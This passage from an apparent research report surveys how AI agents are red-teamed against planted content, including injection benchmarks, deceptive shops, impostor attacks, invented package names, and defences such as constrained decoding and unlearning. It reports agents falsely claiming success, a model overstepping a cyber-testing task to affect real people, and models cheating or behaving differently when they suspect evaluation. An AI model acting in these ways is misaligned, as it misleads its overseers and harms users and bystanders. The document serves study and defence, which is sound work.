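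## Whether red-teaming finds these failures

Security companies, university researchers and journalists found most of the failures described so far, usually by looking for one kind at a time. Whether a developer's own red team would find them depends on what the team changes in its tests and what it counts as a failure.

Much red-teaming changes only the request. In the notation of Zhan and colleagues, the tester searches for a query q that makes the response A(q, e) harmful, while the environment e stays fixed. This works well for learning what a determined user can get out of a model, but poorly for finding failures that begin with an innocent request, because the tester has little reason to send one. Even a tester who does ask for an ordinary program may see only a failed installation, which looks like a minor bug.

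Tests for indirect prompt injection change the agent's environment. The tester sends an ordinary request, plants a command in something the agent will read, and checks whether the agent obeys it. An agent that ignores the command passes, even if it then pays a fake shop.

To count mistakes that need no command, a tester has to check either the outcome of a response or whether the agent made the right choice. Let O(A(q, e), e′) be the outcome when somebody acts on the response A(q, e) in surroundings e′. If an attacker registers a package name that the model invented, A can stay the same while O changes from a failed installation to a malicious one. The tester therefore has to follow the response to its outcome, or at least check every name in it against a list of real ones. For errors of trust, the tester has to know the right choice and compare the agent's choice with it, as Li and colleagues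 did with their pairs of sound and misleading charts.

### What WASP counts

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, built an injection benchmark that later studies use. The agents work in closed copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The user asks for something small, such as adding a thumbs-up to a discussion. The attacker can post issues and comments but can't change the page's layout or edit what others wrote. The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, including deleting the user's project and becoming its co-owner.

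The benchmark separately measures whether an agent leaves the user's task to begin following the planted command and whether it achieves the attacker's goal. Agents began following the command in 16% to 86% of cases but achieved the goal in at most 17%. The published percentages correspond to 84 cases per model. OpenAI's o1 began following the command in 72 of them and achieved the goal in 14, while the other four models in the main comparison began in 19 to 43 and succeeded in one to three. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" because the agents were mostly not capable enough to complete the attack.

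That protection probably doesn't extend to attacks without commands. In WASP, the attacker's task takes several steps and is unrelated to what the user wanted, so the agent can fail at many points. A fake shop succeeds as soon as the agent pays, which is the last step of the job the user gave it. A more competent agent will finish that job more reliably. The chart experiment also suggests this, because about nine in ten of the extra failures were the exact mistake that the misleading chart favoured.

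Evtimov and colleagues also deliberately leave out the fake shop. They criticise earlier tests for giving the attacker control of a whole web page, and note that whoever controls a shop's checkout form can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. This is a sensible reason to exclude such an attacker from an injection test, but another test is then needed to measure how often agents choose the fake shop.

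### The benchmarks of 2026

Several newer benchmarks refine the same measurement. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) addresses the possibility that an agent may seem to resist a command only because obeying it is too much work. It reuses part of WASP and varies the effort by putting the attacker's goal on the agent's current page, one page away, or several pages away. *Harness Matters* (2026) addresses the same problem by pairing attack tasks with ordinary ones, so that an agent that can't do the ordinary task gets no credit for resisting the attack. It also separates the model from the harness, the software that shows the model a page and carries out its clicks, and finds that the harness can change the result substantially.

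The conference reviewers of *Harness Matters* object that fixed attacks soon go out of date. *ANGLER* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier benchmarks, most of which fix every attack before the run starts, and uses an attacker that adapts instead. The same problem affects tests of attacks without commands, because attackers like those behind PromptMink can keep revising their documentation, and a test with one fixed document would understate what they could achieve.

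*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* comes closer to deception because it studies which persuasion techniques draw agents away from their tasks. Across six models, the persuasion succeeded in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. However, the persuasion always accompanies an instruction, so the benchmark still measures obedience. It doesn't cover attacks that contain no instruction, such as a shop that merely looks more trustworthy than its neighbours.

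*SecureWebArena* (2025) is broader, covering six kinds of attack from both hostile users and hostile surroundings. It criticises other benchmarks for recording failures without the reasoning behind them, and scores reasoning, behaviour and outcome separately. Errors of trust need separate scores because an agent that never saw the word "Advertisement" and one that read it and clicked anyway make the same purchase but need different corrections.

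Researchers have focused mostly on injection. InjecAgent, a benchmark listed in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), has 1,054 injection test cases. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a paper on social engineering against web agents, reports that researchers have only recently begun to study deceptive page elements. Experiments such as SusBench, DECEPTICON and Synthetic Web count mistakes that agents make without an injected command, but each uses its own tasks and scores, and none has become a common benchmark as WASP has.

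An agent can therefore get a perfect score on the common benchmark without being tested against other kinds of attack. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that no WASP attack succeeded against its protected agent with any model, even when merely diverting the agent counted as success. This is a strong result against planted commands, but it is no evidence about the fake shop, which is not among WASP's test cases.

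### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Red teams can also have people freely use and attack a working system. In February 2026, in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six OpenClaw assistants their own email accounts, file storage, chat channels and nearly unlimited control of a rented machine. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used them, tried to break them, and wrote up what went wrong.

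Much of the damage did depend on hostile requests. One researcher pressed an assistant with a false deadline until it handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. But several failures needed no openly hostile command:

| Failure | What led to it | Hostile command? |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant kept answering emails it had already answered | The owner told it to check its email and reply when appropriate | No |
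| An assistant's answers broke off on political subjects | Ordinary questions; the model provider's system returned an error | No |
| An assistant took its own messages for those of a twin | A researcher asked two assistants to compare notes | No, though the researcher hoped to start a loop |
| An assistant left two scripts running without end | A researcher asked it to watch a file that each check would alter | No, but the task was a trap |
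| The email server stopped working | A researcher sent more than ten emails with large attachments | No, but the flooding was deliberate |
| An assistant wiped its memory files | A researcher posed as the owner and told it to | Yes |

Assistants also reported success when they had failed. One wiped its own local email setup and then told a researcher that a secret was gone, although the email containing it was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The researcher had pushed hard for the deletion, but nobody had asked for a false report.

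The impostor case comes closest to an attack through the surroundings, although it ended with the researcher giving commands. The researcher changed a display name to match the owner's. The assistant refused in the channel where they had already been talking, because it noticed that the user number was different. In a new private channel, it had no record of its earlier suspicion, accepted the name, and obeyed. Its decisive mistake, trusting a name that anyone could change, came before the harmful orders. An injection benchmark would probably record that the assistant obeyed, but not that it had trusted the display name.

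Shapira and colleagues excluded "hallucinations in isolation" and counted a model's flaw only if it affected the safety or security of real users. An invented package name would meet that condition once an attacker owned it, but nobody in the study registered such names and waited for an assistant to use one. At the start, the researchers had the assistants send greeting emails to people whom the assistants knew only by name. When an assistant couldn't find the right address, a person supplied it, though in a test of recall those lookups would have been results worth counting.

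The study can't show how common these failures are, because Shapira and colleagues did not estimate rates. They wanted to prove that vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep strangers away from an assistant's chat channels, which made some of the failures more likely than they would be in a careful installation.

### What developers and institutes report testing

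Developers describe their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports on weapons knowledge, automated AI research, alignment, hacking skill, and how the models handle requests that touch on the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing or political bias. These tests mostly concern what a model might do for a malicious user or on its own initiative, which differs from the case where an outsider deceives a model that is serving a well-meaning user.

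The card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, covers more of the model's surroundings. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews it under headings that include prompt injection in agentic systems, honesty, and the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries. The registry test measures whether the model would put something harmful into a registry, so it doesn't cover slopsquatting, which depends on the model naming a harmful package that somebody else has put there.

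None of Mowshowitz's headings mentions invented names, deceptive shops or false sources. This is weak evidence of a gap in testing, since he concentrates on what is new in each card, and such tests could appear under honesty or prompt injection. Developers also keep much of their testing private. Evtimov and colleagues complain that many of the benchmarks in system cards are not public, so even a complete card may not show what the test cases contained.

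*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published by OpenAI, studies how agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles that they come across in the middle of long tasks. As with planted content, the difficulty lies in what the agent finds. But an agent should usually heed a warning and doubt a false article, so it could score well on this kind of test and poorly on one that uses planted content.

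The list of traps by Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind gives testers ideas for deceptions to build, but it does not measure any Google model.

Public bodies have tested other things. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested how well models break into computer networks, with the model as the attacker rather than the one being tricked. NIST has worked in 2026 on monitoring AI systems after release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Monitoring could catch an agent installing a newly registered package, but only if someone has decided to look for that.

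### The world after the test

An attacker can act after a pre-release test is over. In Unit 42's main case, a tester who opened the addresses on the day the models produced them would have found nothing there, because the phishing site appeared three weeks later. About 1% of the package names invented by the models in Churilov's study had an owner six months later, so a test that counted only harmful installations could have given different results for the same models in spring and in autumn.

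When a model answers from memory, testers can avoid this problem by counting the names it invents. The model's weights do not change after the test, so its tendency to invent a given name should last until the developer updates it. How dangerous each name is will change, but a tester can treat every name that an outsider could register as a potential failure. An agent that searches first is harder to test because its search results will change.

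Tests of trust go out of date faster, because whether a chatbot repeats a false claim depends on which pages its search returns that day, and a single good article can fill a data void. Germain's hot dog page worked within 24 hours of publication, so a clean test result from the week before would have been accurate but would not have predicted the failure.

Because of problems like this, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that control over advanced models has to rest more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation than on testing before release, though it regards that testing as necessary. The institute is concerned with models that escape control, but its argument is stronger for planted content, because the model's surroundings can change after release even if the model doesn't.

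Testers could keep the test environment current by using the real internet, but this can hurt bystanders. AISI's hacking tests used to give models live internet access by default. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Those tests no longer give live access by default. A test of deception carries less of this risk because the agent is the one under attack, but a false article or a malicious-looking package on the public internet can still mislead uninvolved people.

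The remaining option is to test on isolated copies of the web and the registries. These tests are safe and repeatable, and a tester can register any name in the copies. But the copies become outdated, and a model may detect that they aren't real.

### When a model suspects a test

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes this as part of a wider decline in how easily people can oversee AI systems, some of it faster than the institute expected. OpenAI has acknowledged that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, according to *OpenAI admitió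 que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Gonzales, 2026).

Anthropic tries to measure how far a model acts on the suspicion that it is being tested, not just whether it has that suspicion. A reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal state goes through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored six or more out of ten, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

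The 96% figure alone makes this hard to work out. In 100 such runs, only about four would show the model without any sign of suspicion. If it made no mistake in those four, its true error rate when unsuspecting could still be as high as 53%, because

(1 − 0.53)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.05.

A tester would need thousands of runs to learn much from those in which the model suspects nothing, and those runs might also differ from the rest in other ways.

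Experiments that tell the model it is in a test give more direct evidence, but their results conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The post calls the result very tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, which was an obvious trap.

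Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for did. Success rates rose substantially when the stated purpose was correct and fell when it was wrong. All six models they studied also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model that suspects it is being evaluated may therefore not behave at its best, because it may be trying to pass a different test from the one it is in.

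The two results may be compatible. The line peralice used mentions agent behaviour, so it hints at the purpose of the test as well as revealing that there is one. The models and tasks also differed.

### Why suspicion may matter more for trust

None of these experiments measured whether models invent names or believe planted sources, so the following is an untested argument. Suspecting a test should affect which sources a model trusts more than which facts it can recall. A model that never learned who owns a new GitHub project still won't know the name if it suspects a test. But a model that accepts a false article already has grounds for doubt in its context, and suspicion could be enough to make it re-examine the article.

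Tests of recall should also be harder to recognize as tests, because a request for a short Python program looks like thousands of real ones. A website with one strangely convenient article, or a shop with eight nearly identical products, looks like something a researcher made.

An agent that suspects it is being tested and can search may check names it would otherwise have guessed. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, such checks usually led to the right repository, so suspicion could also reduce agents' errors of recall. But suspicion may not always make a model more careful about sources. A model that takes a shop for a simulation may reason that no real money is at stake and choose carelessly, or assume that the tester only wants to see whether it can complete a purchase.

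The evidence on warnings is mixed too. In the study by Li and colleagues, the general warning about misleading charts helped only slightly, although it more or less revealed what the test was about. But the attacking agent cited in *Say Shibboleth* spotted far more honeypots when its prompt described the signs of one. Perhaps a warning helps only if it describes what to look for.

An experiment could settle much of this. A tester would give the same model a set of programming questions and a set of planted articles, each with and without an accurate statement of what the test measures. If the statement didn't change how often the model invented names but reduced how often it accepted falsehoods, the argument would hold, and test results for errors of trust would need a larger correction before anyone applied them to real use.

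Testers have to decide how to treat a failure by a model that has said it thinks the situation is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues faced this question after the July incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The advice seems right for deception too, since an agent that pays a fake shop because it has wrongly concluded that nothing is real would lose real money outside the test. Avoiding the shop is less reassuring if the agent did so because it expected a trap, since it may not expect one in ordinary shopping.

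### An old practice with a new target

None of this is new to security professionals, who have long sent fake phishing emails to a client's staff and built false login pages to see who types in a password. Birsan tested dependency confusion with planted packages in 2021, and Lanyado applied the method to models' mistakes in early 2024 with an empty package named huggingface-cli. Shapira and colleagues compare their approach to penetration testing, in which a client pays people to break into its systems. Research on web agents also had examples before WASP. Evtimov and colleagues cite one team that altered a product photo imperceptibly so that agents preferred to order the product, and another that misdirected agents with pop-ups that people would know to ignore.

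The objection is right about the idea, but it doesn't explain why the practice is so uneven. Cost can't be the main reason. Churilov estimates that a full sweep for invented package names costs a trivial sum for a company that trains a leading model. A tester can run the sweep offline, against a dated copy of the registry, without planting anything in public.

A likelier reason is that a conventional red team works for the owner of the system it attacks. A bank that hires one employs the staff and owns the computers and the login page. An invented package name involves a model from one company, a coding assistant from another and a registry run by a third. Each company can test its own part and find it working as designed. The companies mostly reasoned this way in their replies to Spira and colleagues, so a red team hired by any one of them could have found the failure and still had no agreed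 place to report it.

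## Defences and how well they have worked in tests

Each of these companies could reduce a different factor in the formula for the expected number of victims, N × p × r × a × (1 − c). A model's developer can lower p by making the model invent fewer package names, a coding assistant or an employer can raise c by checking packages before installing them, and a registry can set r to 0 by stopping strangers from taking the invented names. Researchers have mostly tested ways to lower p, probably because they can do that on their own computers without a registry's help.

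### Keeping invented names out of the answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token a score and picks one of the likelier ones. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes these scores so that a model can't name a package that doesn't exist. The program reads the answer as the model writes it, and starts changing scores only when a Python installation command appears in a block of code. It then compares the package name so far with a list of all 706,618 packages on PyPI. If adding a token would produce letters that no listed name begins with, the program sets that token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a full name on the list.

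Liu and colleagues tested this on five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 rounds of automatically generated requests per model. The program reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. This result follows from the design, because the model can write only names that count as real.

A model kept from inventing a name still has to finish the command, so it names an existing package instead, and the study does not check whether that package suits the task. This could make things worse, because a wrong but real name installs a stranger's code, while an unregistered name only produces an error message. More than half of the names that all five of Churilov's models invent differ by one character from the name of a registered package. That package will often be the one the model should have named, but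 it could also belong to a typosquatter.

The program also covers only installation commands in a chat. It ignores the files where projects list their packages, and nobody has tried it on agents. It has to run alongside the model, so users of a commercial chatbot would depend on the company to add it.

The alternative is to retrain the model. In 2024 Spracklen's team fine-tuned two open models on answers without invented names, which worked but badly damaged their coding. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe a more selective method. The model answers programming questions, and a program looks up every package name in the answers on PyPI. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

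L = 1.00 × L<sub>real</sub> + 1.25 × L<sub>invented</sub> + 1.00 × L<sub>other</sub>.

The first penalty falls as the model becomes more likely to write the real names, and the second falls as it becomes less likely to write the invented ones. The third keeps the rest of the text from changing. Without it, the model got worse at coding and its answers ran on without end. When a question stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

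The table compares these methods. HumanEval is a common test of short Python problems, and the last two columns give the share that the model solved.

| Method | Model | Invented names before | After | HumanEval before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 2.7% | 72.6% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning | CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% | 10.3% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| PackMonitor | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 0% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
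| PackMonitor | CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% | 0% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Unlearning | DeepSeek Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 66.5% | 73.2% |
| Unlearning | DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | 81.1% | 73.2% |

PackMonitor left HumanEval scores unchanged, but this is weak evidence that it does no harm. HumanEval problems ask for a single function and rarely call for an installation command, so PackMonitor probably never intervened. Its measured drawback is that answers took 7% to 28% longer, or at most about 0.6 seconds.

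The unlearning results come from a very small test. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 questions, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on two rewordings of each. This shows that the effect survives a change of wording, but not that it carries over to new tasks. Over four coding tests, the smaller model gained 1.6 points on average and the larger one lost 4.2. A simpler method, which only pushes the model away from invented names, left the larger model's coding intact but reduced its invented names only to 13.8%.

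### Helping the model choose better

Djire and colleagues compared seven methods that neither retrain the model nor forbid any package names. They tested them on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recommended packages for 4,000 tasks, 1,000 in each of four programming languages. For the four methods that helped, the table shows the share of invented packages, averaged over the eight models.

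| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| Retrieval: show the model five packages from the registry that seem to fit | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Self-checking: have the model revise its own list | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Greedy: always take the most probable token | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
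| Nudging: let a second model take over when the first is unsure | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 26.5% |

Retrieval was by far the best method in three languages but the worst of these four in JavaScript, where it increased the rate for seven of the eight models. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their search of npm but did not confirm it. Even in the other languages, retrieval may have had an unfair advantage, because the tasks were based on descriptions of popular packages and the search covered the same registries. The search could easily have found the package behind the task. In Liu and colleagues' test, where the requests came from an automated tester, retrieval helped much less. It reduced DeepSeek Coder's rate from 8.4% to 5.8% and left Qwen2.5-Coder's at about 3.3%.

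A defence that lowers the rate of invented packages can also make answers less useful. In Python, the models named 79,965 packages without a defence but only 17,628 with nudging. A model that recommends fewer packages gives an attacker fewer openings, but may leave out packages that the user needs. With nudging, 29% of one DeepSeek model's Rust programs also had syntax errors, whereas ordinary and greedy output had almost none for most models. Greedy output scored best for usefulness, so it seems a sensible default for small models, although it prevents only about one invention in seven.

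None of the methods worked well when the user's request contained an invented name. Retrieval or self-checking usually worked best, but even with the best method, more than 30% of the packages were still invented for 28 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

Asking a second model for help can also fail simply because it makes the same mistakes as the first. When a small Llama model could not answer 85 requests cleanly, Raj and Sahu's tool passed them to a larger Llama model, which solved only 14. The two models often invented the same names. Raj and Sahu recommend using a second model from another family, but they did not test this. Churilov's 104 shared names suggest that it would help less than hoped.

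### Why an existence check is not enough

The most obvious precaution, looking a package up just before installing it, adds no protection because the installer already does this. The check only spares the user an error message if the package doesn't exist. Once an attacker has registered the name, the check and the installation both succeed.

Checking package names is more useful when it is done early. A wrong name in a project's instructions can stay there for months and spread, as react-codeshift did. Someone who checked the name on the day it was written could have corrected it before an attacker had time to register it.

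To catch a hallucinated name that someone has already registered, a detector has to judge the package itself. Raj and Sahu's tool first checks whether the package exists on PyPI and, if it does, applies a classifier to its name and registry entry. In 385 runs, the tool checked 823 names and flagged 179. Of these, 89 had no package on PyPI, and the other 90 existed but were flagged by the classifier as suspicious. Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check alone would miss half of the hallucinations.

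This result probably overstates the danger. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for pil, which is the import name of the image-processing package Pillow and may have come from correct code. Another 18 were for five similar names, such as skimage, the import name of scikit-image. Together, these six names account for 60% of the flags. Raj and Sahu did not audit the packages, and none is known to be malicious. The result doesn't conflict with Churilov's finding that people registered only about 1% of invented names in six months, because Churilov excluded import names and packages that already existed.

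The false alarms about correct code occur because the tool deliberately uses its table of import names only when PyPI has no package of that name. If it checked the table first, an attacker could register a package under an import name and the tool would accept it. The warnings may still have some use, since a user who lacks Pillow might well try to install "pil".

The classifier combines 400 decision trees and ten features, but a one-line rule does just as well. The rule accepts a package if its registry entry lists a maintainer or a GitHub page. The rule averaged 0.99 and the classifier 0.98 on the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of invented names caught. These scores measure how well each method separates real names from invented ones, not harmless packages from malicious ones. An attacker can create a GitHub page in minutes, and Raj and Sahu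 did not test against an attacker who does this. The classifier can also flag a new legitimate package for months because the package has little history.

### Warnings with a probability

Hillah and colleagues try to limit the harm of false alarms by attaching a probability to each warning. A name that isn't on PyPI gets 0.98. A registered package less than 180 days old gets 0.40 if it has had only one release, 0.30 if its author field is empty, and 0.25 if its description is missing or a single word. If several rules apply, the highest number counts. A company can then, for example, block everything above 0.5 and have a person look at the rest.

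The lower numbers are the researchers' own judgement, which experience can correct. The 0.30 rule starts as if it had already been right three times and wrong seven times. After s more correct warnings and f more false ones, its probability becomes

(3 + s) ÷ (10 + s + f).

Twenty false alarms in a row would reduce it to 0.10.

In the test, six models wrote 1,734 Python programs. The existence check produced 225 warnings, and the rules about age and registry entries added ten more, all about the same two packages. The prompts had asked for both libraries, so the models had not invented the names. Nobody has shown that either package is malicious, and one already had 18 releases. Under the test's definition, all ten warnings were false, so the share of correct warnings fell from 95.6% to 91.5%. At a threshold of 0.5, neither package would have triggered a warning.

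The test therefore shows that such rules can flag a new package with little information in its entry, but it does not show that they catch attackers. The rules seem to interfere little with ordinary work. In the 1,134 programs whose prompts came from a benchmark of realistic tasks, the models invented no packages and the additional rules produced no warnings.

### When an attacker's package counts as real

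Most of these defences rely on the registry to determine which packages are real. An attacker who registers an invented name therefore defeats an existence check. Registration also puts the name on PackMonitor's list, which leaves the model free to write it, and a retrieval system may suggest it. Unlearning builds the error into the model, because the training process treats the registered name as real and makes the model more likely to write it, the opposite of what the developer intended. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning, and warn that nothing in the process would reveal it.

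Churilov's count suggests this is still rare. If a developer had used all 2,282 invented names for unlearning after six months, 25 would have been misclassified, and perhaps only a few of those would have been malicious. But attackers who knew a company relied on the method could register the names its model invents most often.

Spracklen and colleagues recommend using a copy of the package registry that has been checked for attackers' packages. A copy from before the model's release would also help, because it can't contain names that attackers registered after studying that model. It could still contain names they took from an older model, and it would lack every legitimate package published since.

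Churilov's corrections give a rough estimate of how often an outdated package list would flag a real package as invented. Earlier versions of the study used package lists from 2025. In 299 mentions, those lists made a package look invented although it existed by the time the model named it. That is about 0.2% of all package mentions in the study. The rate would be higher in practice, because the study's prompts date from 2024 or earlier and users often ask about newer software.

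An employer might impose a waiting period, refusing any package less than 30 days old, for example, to give others time to discover malware in it. There seem to be no published tests of this defence against package names that models invent. The two packages in Hillah and colleagues' test were 65 and 156 days old, so a 30-day rule would have accepted both. An attacker can also wait until the package is old enough, since a model will go on inventing the same name until its developer updates the model. To guard against malware added later to a harmless package, the rule has to apply to each new version as well, which delays urgent security repairs.

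An approved list avoids dependence on the public registry, but there also seem to be no tests of how well such lists stop invented names. Programmers have to wait for approval whenever they need a new package. Liu and colleagues point out that PackMonitor can use a company's own list in place of PyPI's, although they tested only the PyPI list. Using the company's list would stop the model from suggesting packages that the company would refuse to install.

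### What registries can do

PyPI already blocks many names that models invent. It keeps a list of prohibited names, and it treats names as identical if they differ only in capital letters or in hyphens, underscores and dots. Of the 109 Python names that Churilov originally counted as shared by all five models, 41 could still be registered under these rules. This is only a rough guide, because the 109 included the import names of some real packages.

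A registry could go further and block invented names before anyone registers them. A short list would probably help a lot, since 104 names account for 42% of the five models' mentions of invented names in Churilov's data. Blocking them would also inconvenience few people, because hardly anyone registers these names. But a new model may invent other names, so the registry would have to keep updating the list. No registry has published results from such a programme.

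When npm removes malware, it leaves a placeholder under the package's name, which prevents a second attack but not the first. Placeholders hold 13 of the names that Churilov's models suggest. Another 15 npm names belonged to packages that had since been withdrawn, two of which have malware records. Placeholders also cause errors in detectors, because an existence check finds a package there. A model restricted to registered names could keep recommending such a package, though the user would get only the placeholder.

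Watching for registrations takes less work than blocking names. If the registries had put Churilov's 2,282 names on a watchlist, they would have received 25 alerts in about 27 weeks, few enough for a small team to inspect each package by hand. Churilov did not inspect most of the packages, so the share of useful alerts could be anywhere from 4% to 92%. Unit 42 has not given an equivalent figure for its much longer watchlist of web domains.

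Registries could make the best watchlist, because they can log failed requests to install packages that don't exist. These logs show which missing names people and their software try to install, whereas researchers who question models learn only which names the models suggest. For each name, a log records something close to N × p × a in the formula, including the number of users, which outsiders can't measure. A registry could use its logs to prohibit the most requested names first.

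An attacker could use the same log to choose which names to register. The log would also expose the internal package names of companies whose installers query the public registry by mistake. Alex Birsan had to collect such names from leaked files, whereas a stolen log would contain many of them. Churilov's accidental publication of a list of names is weak evidence that publishing the logs would be safe, because the list did not show how often people had tried to install each name. Registries can use the logs internally without that risk, but none has reported how well this works.

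### Planted pages and deceptive shops

There is much less evidence that defences against planted content work. No registry of true claims or honest shops exists, so nobody can restrict an agent to a list the way PackMonitor does. The usual advice is to compare several sources, check where a page comes from and ask a person before doing anything irreversible.

An agent can be misled even when accurate sources are available. The agents in Shah and Ozgur's experiment could have compared the false article with true ones, but they seldom searched further. A system that forced the agent to compare sources might do better, but the experiment did not include one. Such a system would still have trouble with a data void, where there is nothing to compare. It would also have trouble with a network like Pravda, whose many sites repeat the same claims, unless it counted independent sources instead of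 pages.

Warnings are easier to add, but the tests with charts and honeypots suggest that general warnings do little. Describing the signs of a fake seller might help a shopping agent, though these signs probably vary more than those of a honeypot. There seem to be no comparable results for provenance information, such as who published a page and when.

Human confirmation is the last check before a purchase or an installation. In the DECEPTICON tests, dark patterns misled agents in roughly 70% of attempts and people in 31%. If a person checked every action and their mistakes were independent of the agent's, both would fail in about

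0.70 × 0.31 ≈ 22%

of attempts. That would be a large improvement but still a high rate of failure. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a design that misleads the agent may well mislead the person too. And a person who sees only the agent's summary can miss a hidden fee or a ticked box that they would have noticed on the page.

Only one of the tests of package warnings studied users. Raj and Sahu's 24 participants, fellow students of one of the researchers, rated a version of the detector 4.4 out of 5, and 21 said they would use it. The study did not test whether a warning would stop participants from installing a package they needed to finish their work.
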